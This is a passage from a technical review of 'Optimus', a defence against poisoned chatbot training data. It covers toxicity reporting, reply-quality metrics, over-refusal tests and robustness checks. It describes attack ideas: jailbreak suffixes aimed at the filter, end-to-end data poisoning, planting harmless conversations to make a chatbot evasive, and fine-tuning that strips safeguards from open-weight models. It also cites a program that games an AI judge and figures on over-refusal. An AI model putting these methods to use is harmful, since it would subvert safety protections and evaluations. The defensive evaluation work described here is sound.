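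They also found that a low rate for one wording doesn't guarantee a low rate for another. They had a model write 25 harmless-looking paraphrases of each request and looked for the riskiest one. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance of a harmful reply from Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19%. A test with fixed contexts may therefore include a safe wording of a question and miss a dangerous one.

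Other recent methods are meant for even rarer events. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) adapts techniques from statistical physics, but according to Angell and colleagues, its experiments concern the readability of stories. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion by breaking a rare event into a series of more likely steps and multiplying their probabilities. So far it estimates the chance that one particular token will be the model's top choice, which is much simpler than judging whether a whole reply is toxic.

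### A form for reporting the rate

A tester can avoid most of these ambiguities by publishing the count behind each rate and a few other facts. These must include the attack used, because rewording alone raised one filter's RTR from 0.02% to 46.56%. The table lists these details for two of Optimus's results.

| Item | Dialog-based learning | Specialised data |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Reworded indiscriminate attack, 30% of threads, not adapted to Optimus | Plain toxicity injection, 10% of pairs |
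| Chatbot and defence | DD-BART, Optimus with its own filter and contextual replies | LLaMA-2-Chat, Optimus with Perspective and canned replies |
| Context type | Toxic | Toxic |
| Toxic replies / all replies | 32 / 5,000 | 247 / 3,000 |
| Trained models | 5, separate counts not published | 3, separate counts not published |
| 95% interval, pooled | 0.44% to 0.90% | 7.3% to 9.3% |
| Evaluation classifier's recall | 73%, if it was the retrained one from Weeks and colleagues | 59.67% on validation data |
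| No-attack baseline | 0.64%, from Weeks and colleagues | 13.1% |
| Worst sub-category | Not measured | Risk ignorance, 20.56% |

The counts are reconstructed from the published percentages and the likely test sizes. The intervals cover only chance variation in the sampled replies, so any correction for the classifier's errors must be added separately. With a separate count for each trained model, readers could also calculate the wider interval that a developer needs before training their own chatbot.

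## Checking that the replies are still useful

A chatbot that answers every message with the same polite sentence has an RTR of zero. Optimus's canned replies could produce such a chatbot, because training pairs every flagged context with one sentence, and the chatbot might start using that sentence in ordinary conversation too.

The simplest check is to collect the replies to the 1,000 harmless test contexts and count how often the most common one occurs. If 300 of them are the same sentence, something has gone wrong. This count misses replies that differ only slightly, but tools such as *SDialog* (2025) can measure how varied the vocabulary is and how similar the replies are in meaning.

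A tester with access to the model can also calculate how likely the canned sentence is without sampling any replies. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) does this for a list of refusal phrases by multiplying the probabilities of each phrase's tokens and adding up the results. For one canned sentence y and a context x, the calculation is

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) …

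If this averages 0.05 over the harmless contexts, about 50 replies in 1,000 will be the canned sentence at a temperature of 1.

Cheruvu and colleagues publish neither figure. They measure quality with perplexity, Frechet BERT Distance and GRADE, all on 1,000 harmless contexts.

### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how well the chatbot predicts a reply that a person actually wrote. For a human reply of T tokens,

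PPL = exp( −(1/T) Σₜ log M_θ(rₜ | c, r₁ … rₜ₋₁) )

Lower perplexity is better. A perplexity of 5 means that the model gave the correct next tokens a geometric mean probability of one in five.

Perplexity depends on the probability the chatbot assigns to human replies, not on the replies it generates, so it is bad at detecting canned replies. If a chatbot starts giving a canned reply half the time and otherwise behaves as before, the probability of every human reply halves, but perplexity spreads that loss over all the reply's tokens. For a 12-token reply, perplexity rises by a factor of 2^(1/12), or 6%, which would take LLaMA-2-Chat's no-attack value on the specialised data from 5.46 to 5.78. Even if 90% of the replies were canned, it would reach 6.61. With Optimus and canned replies, the measured value was 6.27.

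Perplexity also depends on whose text the model has to predict. In tests by Weeks and colleagues, BlenderBot's perplexity fell from 38.65 to 1.79 after one cycle of dialog-based learning without an attack, while its GRADE score got slightly worse. They measured the second perplexity on new conversations in which a copy of BlenderBot played the users, and a model can easily predict text like its own.

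Perplexity does reveal gross damage, such as the value of about 229 that Cheruvu and colleagues measured for the rival defence StarDSS.

### Frechet BERT Distance

Frechet BERT Distance (FBD) compares a whole set of chatbot replies with a set of human ones. Xiang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Dialogue Systems with Distribution Distances*, run each context and its reply through a language model such as RoBERTa, which turns the pair into a list of numbers. They then calculate the mean μ and covariance Σ of these lists for the human replies (r) and the generated ones (g):

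FBD = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖ + Tr( Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^(1/2) )

Lower is better. The first term measures how far apart the two sets are on average, and the second how differently they are spread. If each pair were a single number, the second term would be (σ_r − σ_g)², so replies with too little variety would raise the distance. A canned reply doesn't reduce the spread to zero, though, because each pair also includes its context, which still varies. (The usual Fréchet formula squares the first term, so two programs may give different values.)

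When FBD used RoBERTa, its rankings of chatbots correlated with human rankings at 0.80 to 1.00 on six collections. Each collection had only 60 to 150 samples, and some compared only a handful of systems. FBD also gives one score for the whole set, so 20 terrible replies in 1,000 would hardly change it. The method assumes that the numbers follow a normal distribution, which Xiang and colleagues found to be only roughly true.

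### GRADE

*GRADE* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2020) scores how well a single reply follows from its context, from 0 to 1, with higher being better. It uses BERT to encode the context and reply together. It also extracts keywords from both and looks them up in ConceptNet, a network of everyday associations between words. Keywords that are closer together in ConceptNet get a stronger link. A small neural network then combines the BERT encoding and the keyword links into a score.

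GRADE is trained to score a real reply at least 0.1 higher than a false one. Its scores therefore rank replies, and a score of 0.61 has no fixed meaning. GRADE doesn't measure kindness or safety, so an insult that stays on topic can get a good score.

The canned sentence contains almost no topic words, so GRADE should give it a low score, but similar metrics have given high scores to canned replies. In *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems*, Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2022) trained a chatbot to get the highest possible score from several trained metrics, and it often settled on one fixed reply. On one dataset, the MAUDE metric gave the fixed reply 0.985 and human replies 0.898. With another metric, the top-scoring reply to emotional messages was an apology followed by a question about what had happened. The study didn't test GRADE.

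Language models used as judges have a mixed record. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) reports that a program built to fool the judge had an 86.5% win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 while always giving the same irrelevant answer. In *Adversarial Evaluation of Dialogue System Metrics*, Vasselli and Watanabe found GPT-4 effective against ordinary generic replies. A tester who uses a judge could borrow the relevance scale from *M3-DuplexBench* (2026), which gives 2 for a responsive answer, 1 for a vague or generic one and 0 for an irrelevant one.

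Whichever metric the tester uses, they should also use it to score a fake chatbot that replies to all 1,000 contexts with the canned sentence. If the fake chatbot's score is close to the real one's, the metric can't detect the problem.

### Canned replies against contextual ones

Cheruvu and colleagues compared the two kinds of replacement after fine-tuning but before DPO. They averaged the results over the settings in which each kind brought the RTR below the no-attack baseline. Canned replies seemed better on both measures, with an RTR of 1.22% and an FBD of 0.690, compared with 1.86% and 0.754 for contextual replies.

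However, their tables show that these averages cover different settings. Canned replies succeeded in 16 settings and contextual ones in 14. Both extra settings used LLaMA-2-Chat, which has far lower perplexity and FBD than the other models whatever the defence. The next table uses only the 14 settings in which both succeeded.

| Average over the same 14 settings | Canned | Contextual |
|---|---|---|
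| RTR | 0.74% | 1.86% |
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 13.28 | 14.18 |
| FBD (lower is better) | 0.774 | 0.754 |
| GRADE (higher is better) | 0.612 | 0.640 |

Canned replies still give less toxicity and better perplexity, but contextual replies now have better FBD. Contextual replies also score higher on GRADE in 16 of the 18 settings and tie in one. After DPO, they score higher in 5 of 6 settings, by 0.001 to 0.026.

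BlenderBot's results on the specialised data suggest that the canned sentence may have spread to harmless conversations. With Optimus's own filter and canned replies, FBD rose from 0.912 without an attack to 1.161 and GRADE fell from 0.608 to 0.572, while perplexity barely changed, from 9.78 to 9.85. With contextual replies, FBD was 1.019 and GRADE was 0.604. Counting repeated replies would show whether the canned sentence was responsible.

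### What DPO costs in quality and time

A smaller β lets DPO move the chatbot further from its fine-tuned version. The following results are for LLaMA-2-Chat on the specialised data, with Perspective as the filter and contextual replies.

| β | RTR | Perplexity | FBD | GRADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10.9% | 5.86 | 0.102 | 0.610 |
| 0.2 | 8.0% | 5.95 | 0.102 | 0.618 |
| 0.1 | 7.5% | 6.05 | 0.103 | 0.620 |

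Lowering β from 0.3 to 0.1 cuts the RTR by almost a third and raises perplexity by about 3%. Most of the benefit comes from the first step, which lowers the RTR by 2.9 points and raises perplexity by 0.09. The second step lowers the RTR by another 0.5 points and raises perplexity by 0.10. GRADE improves as perplexity gets worse, perhaps because DPO moves the chatbot away from the human replies and towards the style of the writer, whose replies stay on topic.

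As with the RTR, the differences in perplexity may not be reliable. The main experiment lists the same settings as the first row, but its perplexity of 6.00 differs from that row's by 0.14. The first and last rows differ by only 0.19.

The loss of quality was larger on the offensive data. LLaMA-2-Chat's perplexity was 4.27 without an attack and 5.31 after an attack with no defense. Fine-tuning on the replacement replies lowered it to 5.21 (canned) or 4.82 (contextual), but DPO then raised it to 5.96 or 6.22, respectively, which is 40% to 46% above the no-attack value. This increase seems inconsistent with the stated goal of minimal degradation, although FBD and GRADE changed little.

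Optimus also takes about 2.9 hours longer than ordinary fine-tuning on the specialised data. Of its total time, the filter took 0.38 hours, writing contextual replies 1.25 hours, and fine-tuning with DPO 2.49 hours. Canned replies avoid the writing step, which would take nearly seven hours for 12,000 flagged pairs at the same speed. The finished chatbot responds as quickly as an undefended one, but a developer who uses dialog-based learning would need the extra training time in every cycle.

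### When the user is hostile or distressed

These quality scores all come from harmless contexts, so they don't show how the chatbot answers toxic or distressed users. On the offensive data, the undefended poisoned LLaMA-2-Chat had the same GRADE score as the clean one (0.606) and a slightly better FBD, even though it gave toxic replies to 50.8% of toxic contexts. A defended chatbot could likewise give the canned sentence to every distressed user without affecting any of the scores.

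Risk ignorance is the hardest case. Suppose a user mentions wanting to hurt themselves, and the chatbot apologises for not knowing what to say and thanks them for talking. A toxicity classifier may well pass this reply because it isn't offensive, but it doesn't help the user. With OpenAI's filter, canned replies had a lower RTR for risk ignorance than contextual ones, but this may only mean that the classifier doesn't flag the canned sentence.

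*Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) argues that an abrupt scripted refusal can harm someone in severe distress by making them feel rejected and alone. In the interviews for *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), mental health professionals generally supported referring people to human care, but suggested that a chatbot acknowledge the user's feelings first. One user found a standard referral of little use because they feared the crisis line would invade their privacy.

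Since January 2026, California has required companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, according to *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026). Optimus's canned sentence contains no referral. According to the same study of 17 chatbots, current laws and scoring frameworks don't specify what a chatbot should do when a user declines a referral.

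A tester should have people read the replies to the risk ignorance contexts and record whether each one acknowledges the distress and points to suitable help. The tester should also continue some conversations to see what happens when the user declines the help. The canned sentence would neither acknowledge the distress nor point to suitable help, whatever its RTR. Contextual replies should do better because the writer's instructions ask for empathy, but nobody has tested Optimus in this way.

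### Adding a test for over-refusal

Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request because it looks like a harmful one, such as a question about how to "kill" a frozen computer program. Training on stock refusals can make it worse. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples, changing only how the safety examples were worded. Llama-3.1-8B then answered the following shares of the safe prompts in XSTest, a standard over-refusal test:

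| Safety replies in the training data | Safe prompts answered |
|---|---|
| Stock refusal followed by an explanation | 39% |
| Stock refusal only | 48% |
| Explanation only | 71% |
| Explanation that names the specific request | 80% |

The model complied with no more than 6% of harmful requests in any of these versions. Kim and Kim conclude that stock refusals teach a model to react to superficial features of a prompt. Optimus also attaches a canned sentence to hostile messages, which could have a similar effect on harmless messages that merely sound hostile. Kim and Kim's experiment used requests rather than conversations, so this possibility needs its own test.

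A ready-made procedure comes from *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), which uses 214 safe prompts from XSTest and 962 from another test, OR-Bench. A language model labels each response as a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal, and

over-refusal rate = 100 × (direct refusals + indirect refusals) / (all scored prompts)

To add this to a test of a defence:

1. Run the prompts on the base model and on the chatbots from all four comparison runs. Llama 2 models already refuse a lot. In *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), the 7-billion-parameter version refused 60.92% of the time on one harmless labelling task when the instructions didn't insist on an answer.
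2. Count the canned sentence as an indirect refusal by matching its text, since the judge may not recognise it as one.
3. Report XSTest and OR-Bench separately. In a simple average of the two rates, each XSTest prompt counts for about 4.5 times as much as an OR-Bench prompt.
4. Write some harmless conversational messages that sound toxic or troubled, such as a joke about a deadline that is "killing" the user, and score the replies in the same way. Small chatbots like BART may be unable to follow the instructions in the standard tests, whatever the defence.

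For newer base models, the tester should add a harder set of prompts, such as FalseReject. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) found that current models consistently refused only 0.4% to 2.8% of XSTest prompts, but 15.2% to 45.2% of those in FalseReject. It also separates refusals that the model writes from requests that the provider's classifier blocks. A developer who puts a filter in front of the chatbot should also count these separately, or the filter's mistakes will be counted as the chatbot's.

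The over-refusal rate should also stay separate from the rate of harmful compliance. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) combines the two into one XSTest error rate, weighting refusals of safe prompts by 250/450 and compliance with harmful ones by 200/450. A chatbot that refuses everything would have an error rate of 55.6%, and one that complies with everything would have 44.4%. A middling error rate could therefore come from either kind of failure.

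## Judging whether a claim of robustness holds

A defence can keep RTR low and replies useful in every published test and still fail against a better attack. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used stronger attacks to re-test 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The attacks achieved success rates above 90% against most of the defences, although the majority originally had reported success rates near zero.

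Someone reading a paper about a defence can check its claim of robustness with six questions:

1. Did the attack damage its target?
2. Did the attacker know the whole defence?
3. Did the attacker optimise for the final RTR?
4. Did the evaluator try more effort?
5. Did the evaluator run the rival defence fairly?
6. Do the models resemble those in use?

Damage comes first because an attack that leaves its target intact can't show that a defence is robust, however much the attacker knew.

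### Did the attack damage its target?

The optimised suffix aimed at the filter and the generated suffixes aimed at the writer were clearly adapted to Optimus. PromptAttack and the copied jailbreak instruction were not, so the low RTRs in those tests are weak evidence of robustness.

Cheruvu and colleagues got round this problem in their stress test by lowering the filter's recall themselves instead of relying on an attack to do it. This guarantees that the filter is weakened and shows how the later stages perform when it is. Any defence that includes a filter could be tested the same way.

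The experiment has two limits, though. It weakened the filter for only one sub-category at a time, while a real attack could weaken it for all three. It also seems to have lowered recall by raising the threshold for flagging a pair. If so, the filter missed the pairs it scored as least toxic, whereas an attacker would try to get the most harmful ones through.

### Did the attacker know the whole defence?

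"White-box" can mean that the attacker has an exact copy of one part of a system, which is much less than knowing how all the parts work together. For each test of Optimus, the table shows what the attacker had, what they tried to maximise and how much effort went into the attack.

| Attack | What the attacker knew | What the attack maximised | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptAttack | The filter's instructions, but not its model | Mistakes by a surrogate | Nine kinds of edit |
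| Copied jailbreak instruction | The filter and its instructions | Nothing | One existing text |
| Optimised suffix | The filter and its instructions | The filter's "yes" answers | 1,000 rounds on five pairs |
| Generated suffixes | The writer, and a copy of the classifier that scored its replies | Toxicity of each replacement | Ten suffixes per context |
| Reworded conversations | Nothing about Optimus | Mistakes by a public classifier | One synonym tool |

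The white-box tests of Optimus are a strength, since Weeks and colleagues never gave their attacker the defender's classifier. But none of the attacks on Optimus used knowledge of the filter, the writer and the DPO step together.

An attacker with that knowledge might not need toxic text. They could plant harmless conversations about a subject such as a religion or a medical condition, worded so that the filter flags them by mistake. Optimus would replace each good reply, with an apology if it uses canned replies, and DPO would then train the chatbot to avoid the original. The chatbot could become evasive about the whole subject while its RTR stayed near zero. Cheruvu and colleagues didn't test whether this would work, but an evaluator could by measuring the quality of replies on that subject.

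### Did the attacker optimise for the final RTR?

A defence has to keep the finished chatbot from being toxic, so an adaptive attacker should try to make the finished chatbot as toxic as possible. An attack that does this is called end-to-end. The attacker looks for the planted data P* that satisfies

P* = argmax over P in A of RTR( F( C ∪ P ) )

Here C is the rest of the training data, and A contains every set of pairs the attacker could plant within limits such as the injection rate. F is the complete training process, including the defence, and it outputs the finished chatbot.

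None of the attacks on Optimus targeted the whole defence end to end, and the damage they did to one part did not reliably predict the final RTR. A claim that a defence withstands adaptive attackers should therefore be supported by results from at least one end-to-end attack.

Full training runs are too slow for a search that changes one token at a time, so the attacker has to choose among a few broad options, such as how many pairs should target the writer instead of the filter. Shorter training runs on the same base model could rule out the worst options. BART would be a poor substitute for LLaMA-2-Chat because Optimus protected BART completely even without DPO.

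The highest RTR among several planted datasets tends to overstate the true rate because of chance. If 20 datasets are equally harmful but chance makes their RTRs vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest will be about 3.7 points above the true rate on average. The evaluator should therefore train several new chatbots on the dataset with the highest RTR and measure them with new contexts.

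A search that ends with an RTR below 17.3% under the same conditions was not good enough. Its options include every attack that Cheruvu and colleagues tried, so it has missed at least one better attack.

### Did the evaluator try more effort?

The attack on Optimus's writer shows why testing at one level of effort doesn't establish how often an attack would succeed with more. The attacker generated ten suffixes for each context, and at least one worked on 10.54% of contexts. If every context were equally vulnerable and the attempts were independent, each suffix would have about a 1.1% chance of working, and 100 suffixes would succeed on 67% of contexts. If instead a tenth of the contexts were easy to attack and the rest were immune, 100 suffixes would do no better than ten. Based on this one measurement, the success rate with 100 suffixes could be anywhere between 10.54% and 67%.

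In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) measured how extra effort affects a different group of defences, which prepare open-weight models to resist harmful training. Anyone can download these models and train them further. (The paper's fourth version dates from October 2026, and an earlier one has another title.)

A survey of 15 defences against harmful fine-tuning found two strategies. Anchoring is meant to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. Self-destruction lets the model learn it but is meant to make the same training ruin the model's general abilities, leaving the attacker with a useless model. Both are designed for a limited attacker, for example by simulating one step of harmful training, and nothing enforces the protection once the model is public.

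Zloczower and colleagues then tested six of the defences on four models: Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B-β. They trained each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples for three epochs (3,375 steps) at each of three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. At 21 points in each run, the model answered 1,000 harmful prompts, and a judge model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how useful it was for the harmful purpose. They also measured the model's accuracy on 600 multiple-choice questions, because an attacker gains little from a model that no longer works.

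In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by 0.372 on average. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models ended with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, while the undefended one reached 0.528.

The result was less uniform than the count of 72 makes it sound, since the individual increases ranged from 0.022 to 0.520. The next table shows four runs at the highest learning rate.

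| Defence and model | Harmfulness | Accuracy, release → end |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, Llama-2 | 0.013 → 0.393 | 0.451 → 0.537 |
| CTRAP, Zephyr | 0.028 → 0.521 | 0.574 → 0.501 |
| VAA, Qwen3 | Peak of 0.363, then 0.241 at the end | 0.455 → 0.255 |
| VAA, Zephyr | Never above 0.069 | 0.425 → 0.378 |

Vaccine, an anchoring defence, failed completely on Llama-2, because the attack made the model both more harmful and more accurate. CTRAP is meant to make the model collapse, but on Zephyr the attack lowered accuracy by only 7 points. VAA, another anchoring defence, did better. On Qwen3, the attack made the VAA-defended model moderately harmful but reduced its accuracy to about the level of guessing on four-option questions. On Zephyr, VAA kept harmfulness low throughout, but the defended model was much less accurate from the start, at 0.425 compared with 0.664 for the undefended model.

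Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack only once per setting and used one harmful dataset. They also point out that three epochs is a limited budget, so VAA might still fail on Zephyr if the attacker trained for longer.

### Why longer training doesn't transfer directly to Optimus

The attacker in these 72 runs has the model's weights, trains only on harmful data, and decides when to stop. An attacker who only supplies data does not control the learning rate or the number of epochs, so the results are not evidence against Optimus. The six defences that eroded include Vaccine and Booster, which Cheruvu and colleagues left out of their comparison.

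Zloczower and colleagues repeat advice from Carlini and colleagues (2019) to plot an attack's success against its effort and check that doubling the effort doesn't increase success. This method also applies to an attacker who supplies data, for whom effort could mean the number of planted pairs, candidate suffixes or rounds of optimisation.

An attacker could also poison every batch of conversations over repeated rounds of dialog-based learning, which is the closest a data supplier can come to training the model for longer. Optimus might work better here than the open-weight defences because the developer reapplies it in each round, but small amounts of missed toxicity could still build up. The published tests cover only one round, so an evaluator should run five or ten and plot the RTR after each.

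Small changes to an attack can overturn a result. Qi, Wei and colleagues re-tested two defences for open-weight models, RepNoise and TAR, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). According to Zloczower and colleagues, changing the random seed, the learning-rate schedule, the prompt template or the training data was enough to reverse conclusions from the original tests. Qi and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on such defences in their current state.

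*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), which introduced TAR, reaches the more optimistic conclusion that progress on the problem is tractable. It reports that attackers couldn't remove the safeguards even after hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. It also calls TAR the first robust method "under the rigorous red-teaming evaluation that we consider", but the re-test went beyond that evaluation. The 3,375-step attack was several times longer than the hundreds of steps reported for TAR, but TAR wasn't one of the six defences tested, so that experiment doesn't show how long TAR would last.

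An attacker may not need to train the model. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) used simple, well-known methods without fine-tuning to raise attack success rates against protected open-weight models from below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

### Did the evaluator run the rival defence fairly?

Optimus's main rival in the published comparison is StarDSS, which Peng, Chen and colleagues introduced in *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025). StarDSS doesn't delete or replace toxic examples. A guardrail model (a language model trained to recognise unsafe text) reads each training response a few words at a time and estimates the probability V that the response is safe so far. The training loss for each token is then

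V × L_CE + (1 − V) × λ × L_KL

L_CE is the ordinary loss for imitating the response. L_KL measures how far the chatbot has moved from the original safety-trained model, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. The chatbot learns to imitate responses that look safe, while training pulls it back towards the original model on responses that look unsafe.

Cheruvu and colleagues tested StarDSS on the specialised data, apparently with LLaMA-2-Chat as the chatbot. The RTR was 54.3%, only slightly better than the 59.6% with no defence and far above the 13.1% baseline. They averaged this over two trials because another failed to converge. Even when training succeeded, perplexity was about 229, compared with 5.83 for the undefended chatbot.

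They blame the high RTR on the guardrail, which had trouble detecting the toxic parts of the specialised data. They suggest that the instability came from a conflict between the two parts of the loss.

The formula supports that distinction, because errors by the guardrail can't easily explain both numbers. If the guardrail rated everything as safe, V would be 1 and StarDSS would become ordinary fine-tuning. The RTR would be close to 59.6%, much as in the test, but perplexity would be close to 5.83. If the guardrail rated everything as unsafe, the chatbot would stay close to the original LLaMA-2-Chat, which might be bad at predicting small talk but should rarely be toxic. Something else must have gone wrong in training, so the chatbot's results are weak evidence of how well StarDSS works when it trains properly. The evaluation classifier may also be unreliable on replies from such a damaged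 chatbot.

StarDSS had done very well on the same base model in its own paper. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on a dataset of only harmful examples, then measured what percentage of the model's replies to harmful requests GPT-4o judged safe.

| Llama-2-7B-Chat | HEx-PHI requests | AdvBench requests |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 97.27% | 99.81% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 12.73% | 3.27% |
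| Deep Token, an earlier defence | 86.67% | 95.38% |
| StarDSS | 96.36% | 99.81% |

These results are compatible with the poor RTR, because a model can refuse dangerous requests and still agree with a bigot. They also show that StarDSS can train this model without breaking its safety, so the base model alone doesn't explain the instability.

The training settings are one possible reason. Cheruvu and colleagues used the recommended λ of 0.5 and had the guardrail check every five words, but they don't give the learning rate for this test. Their usual rate for LLaMA-2-Chat is 0.0002, while *Shape it Up!* lists 0.000005, a fortieth of that. LoRA often needs a higher rate than full fine-tuning, so 0.0002 wouldn't necessarily be a mistake. But if they kept their usual rate, it could have interfered with a loss that was designed and tuned at a much lower rate.

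The choice of guardrail probably matters less than the guardrails' miss rates suggest. Cheruvu and colleagues used a Llama 3 guardrail. In the original tests, Llama Guard 3 missed 15% to 18% of the harmful examples, depending on its size, while the smallest Granite Guardian model missed 3%. But with the larger Llama Guard, StarDSS made a 1-billion-parameter Llama model answer 90.19% of AdvBench requests safely, slightly more than the 89.42% with Granite Guardian.

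The guardrail could still have failed on the specialised data, because a guardrail that focuses on dangerous requests may not object to agreement with an insult. Peng and colleagues' own theory allows for this. They prove that

harm after training ≤ harm before training + √(2ε) + δ

where harm is the share of harmful replies, ε is the chatbot's average divergence from the original model, and δ is the guardrail's worst-case rate of missing a harmful piece of text. If the guardrail always misses one kind of toxicity, δ is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. The same happens when ε reaches 0.5, because √(2ε) is then 1. (The proof also allows a tighter version, which becomes empty when ε reaches 2.) A chatbot that learns a new conversational style could easily move that far, even if all its training data were harmless.

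The comparison therefore shows that StarDSS performed badly in this particular setup, but doesn't separate a weak defence from a failed training run. Four further steps would:

1. Reproduce the published 96.36% and 99.81% with the same code before changing the data.
2. Train StarDSS on the specialised data at several learning rates, with as much tuning as Optimus had, and publish every trial.
3. Report the guardrail's recall on the specialised data, as Cheruvu and colleagues did for the filters in Optimus.
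4. Run StarDSS with Optimus's filter as its guardrail. The filter already produces a probability, so it could supply V for each part of a response. Any remaining difference would then come from the training method.

The result also affects the wider comparison. Cheruvu and colleagues left out the defences Deep Token and Lisa because StarDSS had outperformed both. That is reasonable if StarDSS works, but if its training failed, the comparison includes no working competitor that changes the training process, even though Deep Token had protected Llama-2-7B-Chat fairly well in the StarDSS paper.

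The multi-level filter had a much fairer test, because Cheruvu and colleagues closely reproduced its published RTRs before comparing it with Optimus. They also deserve credit for reporting the failed StarDSS trial and the extreme perplexity, since readers could not have seen the problem from the 54.3% alone.

### Do the models resemble those in use?

Cheruvu and colleagues presented Optimus in June 2026, but the papers behind its three base models date from 2020 (BART), 2021 (BlenderBot) and 2023 (LLaMA-2-Chat). One design goal was to support base models as they evolve, and tests on these three can't show that Optimus does. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a paper on open-weight safeguards, tests a newer model, Qwen3.5-9B. It also argues that resistance to harmful training is an incomplete standard because users can manipulate prompts or a model's internal activations.

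The age of the models matters partly because results often don't carry over from one model to another. In the experiments by Zloczower and colleagues, the same defence worked on Zephyr but destroyed Qwen3's abilities. In the tests of Optimus, replacing the flagged responses was enough to protect BART and BlenderBot, but LLaMA-2-Chat also needed DPO in several settings.

A newer model in Optimus might follow the filter's instructions more accurately and detect subtler toxicity. But the filter depends on the model's tendency to refuse, and LLaMA-2-Chat refuses unusually often, so a model trained to refuse less might let more toxic conversations through.

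Cheruvu and colleagues have published their code and datasets, so other researchers can run these tests without rebuilding Optimus. Those researchers should replace the chatbot, the filter and the writer one at a time, because changing them together would hide which one changed the results. They also need to re-optimise the jailbreak text for each new filter or writer, since a suffix designed for LLaMA-2-Chat may have no effect on a newer model.
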